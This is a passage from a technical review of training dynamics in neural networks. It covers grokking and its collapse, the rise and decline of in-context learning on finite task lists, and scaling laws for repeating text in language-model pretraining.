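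Near the critical size, a network can also get stuck between the two solutions. Of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training pairs, at least six ended with clearly middling accuracy, and many others paused there before they generalized fully. One network trained on 1,532 pairs reached about 55 per cent accuracy on unseen pairs at step 8 million, stayed there for 10 million steps, and then rose to 100 per cent. Varma and colleagues suspect that it had found a more efficient version of the rule. At step 32 million its loss on unseen pairs began to rise again, and they could not explain why.

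The critical size also depends on where training starts. A network starting from random parameters reached about 70 per cent accuracy with around 2,000 pairs, while networks that had already learned the rule kept about 70 per cent with 800 to 1,000. So two networks trained on the same dataset can give different answers, even after very long training with weight decay.

### A delay that one can calculate

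In ridge regression, the linear model with squared loss and weight decay, the delay can be explained exactly. The earlier example had a single training input, x = (1, 2), with target 1. If the weights start at (1, 1), they are the sum of a part along (1, 2), which affects the prediction for that input, and a perpendicular part, (0.4, −0.2), which doesn't. Only weight decay changes the perpendicular part, multiplying it by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the step size and λ is the weight decay.

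Suppose the true weights are (0.2, 0.4) and the new input is (2, −1), so the right answer is 0. The model initially predicts 1 for this input. With η = 0.1, the training error drops below 0.01 after eight steps, as fast as before. With λ = 0.001, the prediction on the new input shrinks by only one part in 10,000 per step and takes about 46,000 steps to fall to 0.01. Halving λ doubles the number of steps. Starting ten times farther out, at (10, 10), adds about 23,000 steps, because the delay depends on the logarithm of the starting size.

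Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, proved that the same thing happens with many examples. Under gradient descent from random weights, the model fits the training data early, its error on new data stays high long afterwards, and that error eventually becomes as small as one likes. The proof requires enough examples for the size of the true weights, many more parameters than examples, and weak weight decay. The delay grows at least in proportion to 1/λ, so weak enough decay can make it arbitrarily long. Their experiments with 100 examples and 1,000 inputs followed the formulas closely, and two-layer networks showed the same trends.

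In this linear model, the long wait is only the time weight decay needs to erase arbitrary starting weights. A network that learns modular addition must also build the sines and cosines, and the theorem doesn't cover how long that takes. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, looked for a similar formula in small transformers. In 293 runs on modular arithmetic and a related task, the delay was inversely proportional to both weight decay and step size. It also grew with the logarithm of how much the squared norm shrank between memorization and generalization. Predictions of the delay made at the moment of memorization were off by 35 per cent on average. Their measurements are more convincing than their derivation, because the derivation treats the network as linear near a perfect fit. Their own condition for this requires a width well above 2,000,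 but their networks had a width of 128.

### Rounding errors without weight decay

The wait becomes infinite under these formulas when weight decay is zero, but the million-step run used no weight decay, so something else must have favoured the rule there. Varma and colleagues suggest the implicit bias of gradient descent, which under cross-entropy pushes the parameters toward a larger margin. This fits a proof, mentioned in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, that the trigonometric solution maximizes the margin. If this explanation is right, endless training could reach the rule without weight decay.

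Rounding errors may stop a network before it finds the rule. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking in their networks without weight decay or some other form of regularization. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto et al., 2025) traced such failures to rounding errors in the softmax, which gives each answer a probability proportional to e raised to its score. When two answers compete and the right one leads by 17, its probability is 1/(1 + e⁻¹⁷). The usual 32-bit arithmetic rounds 1 + e⁻¹⁷ to exactly 1, so the computed probability is 1 and the loss is 0. The example then stops pushing the right answer's score upward, even though the exact gradient would never reach zero.

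Without weight decay, a network can get there quickly because its parameters keep growing after it fits the training data. If every example reaches this point before the rule has formed, more steps help little. Prieto and colleagues designed two changes to training. One replaces the exponential with a function that grows slowly, x + 1 for positive scores and 1/(1 − x) for negative ones. A lead of 17 over an answer with score zero then gives a probability of 18/19, or about 0.95, and leaves a usable gradient. The other removes the part of each update that points along the current parameters, so that a step can't lower the loss just by scaling them up. They proved that the remaining part still lowers the loss if the step is small enough.

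### Collapse after a million steps

A network that finds the rule can later lose it. Prakash and Martin (2025), in *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, trained a three-layer network for 10 million steps on 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, 100 of each. At 200 images per step, that is 2 million epochs. They used the squared loss and no weight decay, and multiplied the usual starting parameters by eight to produce grokking. Accuracy on the 10,000 test digits began to climb steeply after about 100,000 steps and peaked near step 1 million. By step 10 million it had fallen to about 50 per cent, although the network still classified every training digit correctly. They named this collapse anti-grokking.

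*Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (Prakash and Martin, 2026) repeated the digit experiment with a starting scale that was smaller than the original experiment's but still four times the usual one. It also added a transformer that learned addition modulo 113. The table gives the average accuracy in each phase, in per cent.

| Phase | Digits: training / test | Addition: training / test |
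|---|---|---|
| Before grokking | 73 / 49 | 100 / 40 |
| After grokking | 100 / 89 | 100 / 97 |
| After the collapse | 100 / 62 | 100 / 68 |

They describe the collapse as a return to chance, which would be 10 per cent for digits and below 1 per cent for addition. But their figures show that the networks lost a large part of their ability to generalize, not all of it.

In anti-grokking, unlike ungrokking, the dataset never changes. Varma and colleagues' account relies on weight decay, so it does not predict anti-grokking. In the digit experiment, mild weight decay almost prevented the collapse, and accuracy slipped only a little from its peak before leveling off. Prakash and Martin do not report the weight decay or the number of steps for the addition run, so the comparison relies on the digit experiment.

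They attribute the collapse to a few abnormally large weights. To detect them, they shuffle the entries of a layer's weight matrix and compare its eigenvalues with the range expected for a random matrix. After shuffling, an eigenvalue falls far outside that range only if some individual weights are extreme. They call such an eigenvalue a correlation trap. In the digit networks trained without weight decay, they found no traps before the collapse and an average of 7.5 in the first layer and one in the second afterwards. Some of the strongest patterns in the first layer had also come to resemble individual digits, which would fit a return to memorizing.

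This evidence shows that the traps and the collapse appear together, but Prakash and Martin did not remove the large weights to see whether accuracy recovered. With weight decay, accuracy barely fell even though they found two traps in the first layer and one in the second, so a few traps are evidently not enough to cause a collapse. Martin developed the software that counts the traps, so an independent test would help.

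Rounding in the softmax cannot explain the digit result, because the squared loss uses no softmax and the runs used 64-bit numbers. The optimizer is a plausible cause. All the digit runs used Adam, which rescales updates so that parameters can keep moving at nearly full speed after the gradients have become tiny. Repeating the runs with plain gradient descent would show whether this matters.

The addition network shows more clearly what went wrong. At peak accuracy, three frequencies carried 89 per cent of the energy in its input layer (the sum of the squared weights after splitting them into waves). After the collapse, the same three were still the strongest but carried only 12 per cent. The rule seems to have survived, but other frequencies now held most of the energy.

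The first digit run would have looked like memorization if stopped at 100,000 steps and like success if stopped at a million, so neither early memorization nor late success shows how a run will turn out with more training.

### Is grokking an artefact?

Many of these experiments use tiny networks, artificial tables and settings chosen to bring out the effect. According to Xu and colleagues, Jeffares and van der Schaar argued in 2025 that grokking and similar surprises may appear only in very specific situations and matter little in practice. The experiments give this view a good deal of support, since the delay shrinks or disappears with more data and the digit networks needed inflated starting weights to show it. Xu and colleagues conclude that suitable settings can remove the delay without changing the architecture or the learning algorithm.

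One reply is that grokking also occurs in other settings. Xu and colleagues cite reports of it in image classification, in large language models and in a learning method that uses neither neural networks nor gradient descent. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes it in a diffusion model, a type of network that generates images by removing noise. The model was given the numbers as images and still learned periodic features that combine by the trigonometric identities. This extends the finding to another architecture, though the task is still modular addition.

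On some algorithmic tasks, however, networks do not normally memorize the answers long before they learn the rule. In *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization*, Lee and No (2026) trained small transformers to fill in the score table that biologists use to align two strings of DNA letters. They attached four random bits to each answer, which stayed fixed throughout training and could only be memorized. With larger datasets, the networks fitted the rule-based table before the four bits. They began learning the rule before they had finished memorizing, and the partial rule seemed to help them fit the training examples.

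The alignment networks reached high accuracy on new strings in the fewest steps with a medium-sized dataset, and needed more steps with larger datasets. To find out why, So and colleagues studied a simpler task called Rule 90, where a cell becomes 1 exactly when its two neighbours differ. Neither neighbour predicts the result by itself, but in a small random sample one of them will correlate slightly with it by chance. This correlation weakens as the sample grows. When So and colleagues biased the training examples to include such correlations, the networks learned the rule faster, even when tested on unbiased examples.

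The competition between solutions could matter even without a sudden jump. Varma and colleagues expect large models to contain many circuits that differ in efficiency and learning speed, while the sharp jump on arithmetic tables requires that there be no intermediate solution between memorizing the answers and learning the rule. They also suspect that the same competition explains why transformers trained without weight decay can lose in-context learning, the ability to solve a task from examples in the input. In reinforcement learning, too, a language model can keep improving on new maths problems after it has mastered the only one in its training set. If many small circuits replace memorized answers at different times, overall accuracy on new data may rise smoothly, and the curve won't show how many replacements are still to come.

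## Transformers trained on a finite set of tasks

Networks can also do the reverse of grokking, first learning a general method that works on new tasks and then, with more training, replacing it with stored answers. The clearest cases involve in-context learning, in which a network learns from examples in its input (the prompt) without changing its parameters. Most of these experiments use a fixed, finite list of tasks but build new prompts from it at each training step, so a network can memorize the tasks without seeing the same prompt twice.

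### Labels in the prompt and labels in the parameters

*The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan et al., 2023) trained a 12-layer transformer on images of 1,600 handwritten characters. Each character had 20 images and a label that never changed. A prompt contained eight labelled images and then a ninth, whose label the network had to predict. Three of the eight always showed the same character as the ninth. The network could copy the label from a matching image in the prompt (in-context learning) or recall it from its parameters (in-weights learning). Either method gives the right answer on every training prompt.

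To test in-context learning, the researchers filled the prompt with images of two characters and labelled them 0 and 1 at random, so that stored labels were useless and guessing gave 50 per cent accuracy. To test in-weights learning, they kept the usual labels but left the ninth image's character out of the other eight images.

Earlier experiments with the same settings had stopped at 500,000 steps, when in-context learning was still improving. Singh and colleagues ran most of their networks for up to 50 million steps. Accuracy on the in-context test peaked and then declined until the networks no longer learned in context, while accuracy on the in-weights test rose slowly. The decline did not show in the training loss, which fell throughout.

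Training on more characters raised the peak of in-context learning and slowed its decline. With 256,000 labelled images in both cases, 12,800 characters with 20 images each preserved in-context learning better than 1,600 characters with 160 each. Making some characters common and others rare, as words are in language, also delayed the decline, but an extreme imbalance kept in-context learning from appearing at all. Deeper networks lost the ability about as fast as shallower ones.

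Weight decay was the only remedy that seemed to stop the decline rather than slow it, at least during the runs. This suggests that copying a label from the prompt takes smaller parameters than storing all the labels, just as the rule for modular addition took smaller parameters than storing the answers. Decay helped when applied to the image encoder or to the feed-forward layers, which process each position in the prompt separately. It did not help when applied only to the attention layers, which move information between positions.

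Training moves the network away from a method that already gives the right answers, and Singh and colleagues suspect this happens because attention never matches images perfectly. It always gives some weight to the wrong images, which limits the probability the network assigns to the right label. Stored labels can raise that probability and so lower the loss further.

### What replaces in-context learning

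In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with a two-layer network, 12,800 characters and only two labelled images per prompt. A hybrid method took over, in which the network used stored links between characters and labels to choose among the labels in the prompt. By the end of training, it chose the right label 98.7 per cent of the time when that label was in the prompt but attached to the wrong image, and did barely better than chance when the label was missing.

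The two methods share parts of the network. During the in-context phase, the first layer copies information about each image to the position of the label that follows it. The second layer then finds the label whose image matches the query and copies it to the output. As the hybrid takes over, the first layer stops attending to the images, and the second layer finds labels by their stored links instead. The researchers checked this by replacing the second layer in copies of the network saved throughout training with the second layer from the end of the run. In copies saved after the early phase, the swap hardly changed the network's behaviour, so the change of method must have come from the first layer.

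This sharing helps explain why in-context learning appears at all. When the labels changed at random from prompt to prompt, so that only the prompt could supply the answer, a network starting from scratch stalled for a long time, but one that started with the second layer of a finished hybrid network learned quickly. As the hybrid slowly forms, it thus supplies a part that in-context learning can use before the hybrid is complete. However, networks that had already completed the hybrid did not develop in-context learning when they moved to the ordinary prompts.

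When the researchers made the matching image in the prompt identical to the query image, rather than another drawing of the same character, the small network kept using in-context learning to the end of the run. This supports the idea that imperfect matching drives the decline. A 12-layer network with the same change also showed no sign of decline, but a 12-layer network without it had not fully lost the ability by then, so this result is weaker evidence that the change preserves in-context learning permanently.

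The effect also occurs without images. Singh and colleagues had already found it with inputs taken from a language model's vocabulary, and *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) reports it in an artificial classification task with 16 fixed ways of assigning labels.

### Two ideal predictors

In a regression version of the problem, the memorizing and generalizing solutions both have exact formulas. A task is a list of D weights, w. Each example pairs a random input x with a target y = w·x + noise, where the noise has variance σ². All examples in a prompt come from one task, and the network must predict the target for a new input. Training draws the task from a fixed list w₁, …, w_M, which the experimenter sampled once from a normal distribution. The inputs and noise are newly sampled for each prompt.

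The memorizing predictor is the posterior mean over the M training tasks. It estimates the weights as

ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢwᵢ, where pᵢ is proportional to exp(−Σⱼ(yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)² / 2σ²).

Here j runs over the examples in the prompt, and the pᵢ add up to 1. A training task has a large pᵢ if it fits those examples well. No other predictor has a lower expected loss on the training tasks.

The generalizing predictor is ridge regression,

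ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where the rows of X are the inputs in the prompt, y lists their targets and I is the identity matrix. This is the best predictor for tasks drawn from the whole normal distribution, and the training tasks appear nowhere in it.

Take one dimension, σ² = 0.25, and two training tasks with slopes 1 and −1. Suppose every example in the prompt has x = 1 and the noise happens to be zero. The table shows the estimated slopes for a new task with slope 0.5 and for the training task with slope 1.

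| Examples in prompt | New task: memorizing / ridge | Training task: memorizing / ridge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.964 / 0.400 | 0.999 / 0.800 |
| 4 | 1.000 / 0.471 | 1.000 / 0.941 |
| 16 | 1.000 / 0.492 | 1.000 / 0.985 |

On the new task, more examples make the memorizing predictor put more weight on the wrong slope. On the training task, it beats ridge regression, especially when the prompt is short. A network that behaves like ridge regression therefore has not minimized its training loss on a finite list of regression tasks, whereas in modular addition the rule fits the training data perfectly.

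### A threshold in the number of tasks

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) compared transformers with the memorizing predictor and ridge regression. They used eight-dimensional tasks and trained their main network, which had eight layers, for 500,000 steps with 256 prompts per step. When trained on up to about 64 tasks, the network matched the memorizing predictor and did badly on new tasks. With more training tasks, it moved toward ridge regression and clearly outperformed the memorizing predictor on new tasks.

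They then doubled the run to 1,000,000 steps. With 32,768 tasks, this raised the number of prompts per task from about 3,900 to 7,800. With shorter lists of tasks, the longer run brought the network closer to the memorizing predictor, as might be expected from more prompts per task. Above a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (16,384 and 32,768), however, it brought the network closer to ridge regression. Larger batches gave the same threshold.

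Raventós and colleagues trained a smaller, four-layer network for longer, running 2 million steps with 512 prompts each. Its threshold lay between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. With few tasks, the network approached ridge regression and then turned toward memorizing. The time at which it came closest to ridge regression grew like M^0.47, where M is the number of tasks, so four times as many tasks roughly doubled it. Above about 1,000 tasks, the network instead kept approaching ridge regression until the run ended.

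The researchers took the break as a sign that training works differently above the threshold, and that the networks there are not just networks that have yet to finish memorizing their tasks. In support of this, networks trained on many tasks lay in the same low-loss region of parameter space as networks given a new task in every prompt, while high-loss barriers separated networks trained on fewer than 8,192 tasks from those given new tasks. The researchers acknowledge that all the runs were finite and used a shrinking step size, so a very late switch to memorization remains possible.

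Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold but also reduced accuracy somewhat. Making the small network wider or deeper raised the threshold. Increasing the dimension from 8 to 32 raised it about fourfold, even though the number of tasks needed to cover the space of possible tasks grows exponentially with dimension.

### Moving toward both predictors

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) disputes the claim that longer training above the threshold only brings a network closer to ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues had measured the network's distance to each predictor separately. Wurgaft and colleagues also calculated a relative distance, which is 0 when the network matches the generalizing predictor and 1 when it matches the memorizing one. In networks that still generalized well after 100,000 steps, both distances were shrinking,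 but the distance to the memorizing predictor was shrinking faster.

A two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. The generalizing predictor is at (0, 0), the memorizing predictor is at (1, 0), and the network is at (0.2, 1), where the second coordinate represents errors that neither predictor makes. If training moves the network to (0.4, 0.1), its distance to the generalizing predictor falls from 1.02 to 0.41 and its distance to the memorizing predictor falls from 1.28 to 0.61, but the relative distance rises from 0.37 to 0.40. A network can therefore get closer to ridge regression while slowly drifting toward memorizing.

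Wurgaft and colleagues go too far in calling their result a refutation. Their regression examples had 256 and 512 tasks, fewer than the threshold that Raventós and colleagues found even for their small network, and Raventós and colleagues also saw a late turn toward memorizing below that threshold. The new measurements show that a network can approach ridge regression for a long time and still turn toward memorizing later, but they don't show that this happens with 32,768 tasks.

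The broader argument comes from a theory of how the two predictors trade off fit against complexity. Wurgaft and colleagues model a network's output as a weighted average of the two. The logarithm of the memorizing predictor's weight divided by the generalizing predictor's weight is

γt^(1−α)ΔL − ΔC.

Here t is the number of training steps, ΔL is how much lower the memorizing predictor's loss is on the training tasks, and ΔC is how much more complex it is. The researchers estimated each predictor's complexity as the compressed size of the code and data it needs. The constants γ and α, and an exponent inside ΔC, come from fitting the formula to trained networks.

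At first the complexity term dominates, which favours the generalizing predictor. The fit term grows with training and overtakes it at

t* = (ΔC / γΔL)^(1/(1−α)).

Adding tasks makes the memorizing predictor more complex and reduces its advantage in fit, and both changes delay the switch. For example, if α is 0.5, doubling ΔC and halving ΔL multiplies t* by 16. With enough tasks, a network would appear to generalize permanently in any run that someone could afford.

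The formula closely matched the networks' predictions, including in runs that the researchers had not used to fit it. It also correctly predicted that the time to the switch grows more than proportionally with the number of tasks. The formula is less well supported at very large t. With a constant step size, some networks levelled off before they fully matched the memorizing predictor. Shrinking the step size during training removed this plateau in some runs, but the plateau returned with longer training, or when the initial increase in step size lasted 5,000 steps instead of 500.

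### A race between two circuits

Another explanation of the threshold depends on learning speed. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, trained a one-layer transformer on a fixed set of items, each with one of two labels. Each prompt contained 100 labelled items, and the network had to label a repeat of one of them. When the set had many fewer than about 10,000 items, the network memorized the labels and never learned to copy them from the prompt, but it did learn to copy when the set had many more.

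A feed-forward network of the same kind could memorize up to 50,000 items, so limited capacity cannot explain this switch. The time needed to memorize grew as the number of items to the power 0.7, so twice as many items took about 1.6 times as long, while the time to learn copying does not depend on the number of items. The circuits for memorizing and copying develop largely independently, but whichever reduces the loss first leaves a smaller gradient for the other. About 250 networks that differed only in their random starting parameters were trained on 9,666 items, close to the threshold. Some learned to copy fairly early, and the rest never did.

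Nguyen and Reddy also predicted that the threshold would grow like N^(1/0.7), or N^1.43, because learning to copy takes time proportional to the prompt length N. They measured an exponent of 1.41, which is good evidence that a race sets this threshold.

Winning the race does not make copying permanent. Once the network copies well, memorization slows sharply but continues. In a simplified version of the network, with weight decay λ on the strength w of the copying circuit, the loss is approximately

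ce^(−w) + λw²/2,

where c shrinks as the stored answers improve. The minimum over w satisfies weʷ = c/λ. With λ = 0.001, the best w is about 5.2 when c = 1, about 0.57 when c = 0.001, and about 0.01 when c = 0.00001. Copying fades because decay keeps shrinking a circuit that the network no longer needs. Without decay on w, copying stays.

This result can be reconciled with the image experiments, in which weight decay preserved in-context learning. The decay helped there when it acted on the parts that store labels, but here it acts mainly on the part that copies them. The results still conflict for runs with no decay, in which Singh and colleagues also saw in-context learning disappear. This may be because the two circuits share a second layer in their network but are separate in Nguyen and Reddy's simplified one.

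### How many tasks a network can store

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found evidence for two separate limits, one set by speed and one by storage. They trained a two-layer transformer on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains. Each chain has ten states and a table of 100 probabilities, which gives the chance of moving from each state to each possible next state. A network can predict the next state by counting what followed the current state earlier in the sequence, which works for any chain. It can also identify which training chain produced the sequence and use the stored table for that chain. This second method needs a shorter sequence to predict well.

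With fewer than about 94 chains, the network used stored tables without first learning to count. With somewhat more, it learned to count first and switched to stored tables later. The order depended on how quickly the network learned each method. Slowing the learning of the counting circuit roughly doubled the 94-chain threshold, and speeding up memorization by giving the network each chain's identity raised it tenfold.

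To look for an upper limit on the number of chains, K, they measured how long the network took to go from counting to a training loss lower than any counting method can reach. This time grew roughly in proportion to 1/(7,000 − K)². By that formula, the change takes 25 times as long with 6,300 chains as with 3,500, and never happens with 7,000 or more.

A second estimate used partial memorization. With more than about 256 chains, the network memorized only some of them. The share it would eventually memorize, extrapolated to the end of learning, fell linearly with the number of chains and would reach zero at about 5,000. Gibson and colleagues regard the two estimates as consistent, but they imply opposite outcomes for a network trained on 6,000 chains. Both also depend on extrapolation, because near the limit the loss is still falling when a run ends.

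The limit seems to come from the network's size. In the memorizing phase, the network condenses the sequence into a vector that identifies the chain, and a feed-forward layer turns that vector into probabilities. In the researchers' simplified model of this circuit, the number of chains at which the model lost its advantage over counting grew roughly exponentially with the vector's length, up to a length of about 100. This threshold fell tenfold when they removed one hidden layer from the final feed-forward part. A larger network should therefore have a higher limit.

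### Whether memorization is postponed or prevented

If limited storage prevents memorization, a learner with unlimited storage should always memorize eventually. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, studied such a learner, kernel regression, on the regression task. Kernel regression predicts from similarities between inputs, using a fixed measure of similarity, and can represent more complicated functions as it gets more data. It first learned the average training task. Next it learned terms that multiply three numbers from the prompt, such as a target, an entry of that target's input and an entry of the new input, which are enough to approximate ridge regression. Finally it learned the higher-order terms that pull predictions toward individual training tasks, and its error on new tasks rose again.

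In this account, the generalizing solution is a simplified version of the memorizing one, and the learner passes through it before memorizing. The number of tasks matters because a longer list of random tasks more closely resembles a smooth normal distribution. Turnbull and Simon tested this in transformers by making the list more like a normal distribution without changing the number of tasks, and memorization came substantially later. This result supports the view that more tasks postpone memorization, though their theory doesn't cover networks of limited size.

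Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, solved the opposite case, a one-layer network with a simplified, linear form of attention and few weights. They trained it on a fixed set of prompts, one per task, and calculated where gradient descent ends after unlimited time. With few tasks, the training error approached zero while the error on new tasks rose. With many tasks, the error on new tasks fell throughout, so the network keeps the general solution even after unlimited training. However, Turnbull and Simon point out that linear attention cannot represent the memorizing predictor, so this result doesn't show whether ordinary transformers would also keep the general solution.

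Weight decay could also make a threshold permanent. In the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues, the advantage in fit keeps accumulating while the complexity penalty stays the same, so the formula eventually favors memorization for any finite list of tasks on which memorization fits better. Weight decay's penalty on large parameters never becomes negligible, so there could be a number of tasks beyond which the better fit never outweighs the penalty for storing them, much like the critical dataset size in modular addition. But the main threshold experiments used no weight decay, so it can't explain their results.

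For ordinary transformers without weight decay, it remains open whether the threshold persists with unlimited steps or only delays memorization. Longer runs may not settle this, since both leading accounts predict extremely long waits near the threshold. A better test would start with a network that has already memorized more tasks than the threshold, perhaps because it had help identifying them. If it kept the memorized tasks after the help ended, the threshold would reflect how hard memorization is to reach. If it switched to the general method, as networks do in grokking, that would be strong evidence that the threshold is permanent.

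## Language models that reread a fixed body of text

A language model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a large body of text. In the experiments on finite task lists, most prompts were new, but a model that trains for several epochs on a fixed corpus is trained on the same sentences in each epoch.

Before 2024, most developers trained their models on each text only once. They now repeat text because computing power is growing much faster than the supply of text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) puts the growth in computing power spent on pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, at about fourfold a year, and the growth in web text at 3 per cent a year. A common rule is to train a model on about 20 tokens per parameter. Since computation is proportional to parameters times tokens, four times the computing power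 calls for twice the text.

High-quality text is even scarcer. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (Zuo, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) says that Phi-4's developers reported gains from up to 12 epochs on synthetic data, and that OLMo 3's developers capped repetition at four to seven passes.

### The four-epoch rule

The first widely used guidance on repeating data came from Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters, some for as many as 1,500 epochs, and measured the loss on held-out text. An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens had a final loss only 0.5 per cent higher than one trained for a single pass over 178 billion. Developers concluded that repeating text for about four epochs is nearly as good as training on fresh text.

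For a corpus of U tokens and R repeats after the first pass, Muennighoff and colleagues estimated that training is worth a single pass over

D′ = U + 15U(1 − e^(−R/15))

tokens. Four epochs (R = 3) count as 3.7U and 16 epochs as 10.5U. However large R becomes, D′ never exceeds 16U. By this formula, endless training would do no harm and would be as good as one pass over 16 times as much text.

In practice the loss can rise again, as it did in some of the team's own runs, including models trained for 44 epochs. The team left this out of the formula because they expected suitable regularization to prevent it.

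### When more passes do harm

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, replaced the formula with one that includes overfitting, the learning of details in the training text that don't help with other text. For a model with N parameters, its simplest version is

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P·R·N/U.

E is the loss that remains because language is partly unpredictable. The second term is the cost of a small model and the third the cost of too little training, with repeated tokens counted in full. The last term is the cost of overfitting. As R grows, the third term shrinks toward zero while the last grows without limit, so the loss must eventually rise. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best number of epochs:

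1 + R = (βB·U^(1−β) / PN)^(1/(1+β)).

If β is 1/3, for example, quadrupling the text doubles the best number of epochs, and doubling the model's size cuts that number by about 40 per cent.

Lovelace and colleagues compared a more flexible version of their law with an older formula by training the models that each recommended. For 500 million tokens and the largest computing budget they tried with that dataset size, the older formula gave 950 million parameters and seven epochs, while theirs gave 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs. Perplexity, which is e raised to the loss, was 19.34 for the first model and 17.73 for the second. The runs used to fit the law stopped at 16 epochs, so it offers little evidence about the loss after thousands of epochs.

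Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repetition by finding how much fresh text would have given the same loss. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh ones. The average repeated token fell to half the value of a fresh one after four or five epochs when the whole run had up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs when it had 300. About a quarter of the repeated runs that they could compare with a single pass over the same text ended up worse than that single pass, which the formula of Muennighoff and colleagues does not allow for.

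The best number of epochs also depended on the size of the model. On a fixed corpus of one billion tokens, the best number fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about four for one with 2 billion. When the corpus grew in proportion to the model, the best number stayed near four on web text. On computer code, it was about three.

Showing a model each portion of the corpus several times in a row, instead of once per epoch, raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte. None of these runs used weight decay, which reduces the harm from repetition.

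### Larger corpora and longer gaps

In *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025), Yan, Wen and colleagues trained a model with 0.3 billion parameters for 100 epochs on corpora of 0.2 to 2 billion tokens. They looked for the number of epochs, K, at which training on the repeated corpus was only as good as one pass over fresh text 0.75K times as large. K was about 5.2 for one billion tokens, and it rose with the logarithm of the corpus size.

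They proved a similar result for linear regression with noisy labels. Training for K epochs on n examples is almost as good as training once on K times as much data, as long as K is much smaller than log n. With many more epochs, the benefit levels off at a constant times log n. The remaining error is then about σ²d/2n, where d is the number of weights and σ² is the variance of the noise. Further passes can't remove this error, because it comes from the noise in the n labels.

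In this theorem, more epochs do no harm if each length of run uses its best step size, which shrinks roughly like 1/K. The theorem therefore compares separate runs, with longer ones taking smaller steps, and does not describe one run that continues at the same step size.

Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026) found the opposite trend in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*. Their 85-million-parameter model reached its lowest loss on held-out text after about 14 epochs on the smallest corpus (10 million tokens) and about nine on the largest (100 million). The largest corpus still allowed about six times as many training steps before the loss rose. Yang and colleagues used much smaller corpora than Yan and colleagues, and measured when repetition starts to raise the loss rather than when repeats lose a quarter of their value. It is unsettled whether a larger corpus also allows more passes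 before the loss rises.

The gap between repeats may also matter. Zuo and colleagues tested a 100-million-parameter model on text it had read earlier in training. The model did better on that text than on unseen text, and this advantage was greatest about 150 million tokens after the reading and had mostly faded after 1 to 5 billion.

They then trained models on the same 0.8 billion tokens of maths text over and over, mixing in web text to lengthen the gaps between repeats. Accuracy on new maths problems peaked after about 30 epochs when a full cycle had 0.85 billion tokens, and after about 175 when it had 1.6 billion. Longer gaps explain only part of this, because the web text also added variety. A mixture with 6 per cent web text did far better than maths text alone, although it barely lengthened the gaps.

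These tests measure how long a model retains a text. To measure how much it stores, Morris and colleagues (2025) developed statistical tools that separate intended from unintended memorization.

### Unlimited computing power and 200 million tokens

Kim and colleagues asked how low the loss could go with limited text and unlimited computing power. They used a fixed corpus of 200 million tokens of web text. Under standard settings, a 300-million-parameter model overfitted after too many epochs. Larger models did not solve the problem. Even when the researchers tuned the number of epochs for each size, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

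Much stronger weight decay, which in the arithmetic experiments favoured a rule over stored answers, made larger models useful again. The standard setting is 0.1. The best settings were 0.8 and 1.6 for models with 150 and 300 million parameters, and 3.2 for those with 600 million and 1.4 billion. With N in billions of parameters, the loss then followed

L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43.

This gives a loss of 3.60 for 300 million parameters, 3.47 for 1.4 billion and 3.433 for 14 billion. The loss approaches but never reaches 3.43, the asymptote.

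Kim and colleagues also trained ensembles, groups of models that differ only in their random starting parameters and the order of their data. An ensemble predicts by averaging its members' scores for each possible next token. The table's last column shows how many times as much text the standard recipe would need to reach the same loss.

| Recipe | What grows without limit | Loss | Text needed by standard recipe |
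|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | Nothing (best model found) | 3.75 | 1 |
| Strong weight decay | Size of one model | 3.43 | 2.29 times |
| Ensemble of 300-million-parameter models | Number of models | 3.27 | not given |
| Ensemble of ever larger models | Number and size of models | 3.17 | 5.17 times |

Lowering the loss from 3.75 to 3.17 multiplies the probability given to the correct next token by about 1.8, in the geometric mean.

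None of these limits takes the number of training steps to infinity. For single models with strong weight decay, Kim and colleagues chose the number of epochs that gave the lowest loss, which was 16 for the two smaller sizes and eight for the two larger. The asymptote of 3.43 therefore applies to an infinitely large model that rereads its text only a modest number of times. Under standard settings, training a model of fixed size for longer eventually raised the loss.

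The asymptotes are less certain than the improvement. The curve for single models has three adjustable constants and is fitted to only four model sizes, so a close fit is weak evidence. The 3.17 figure comes from fitting another curve to asymptotes that were already extrapolated. But the models that Kim and colleagues trained show most of the gain. Their best single model matched the standard recipe given 2.09 times as much text, and an ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models matched the recipe given 3.75 times as much.

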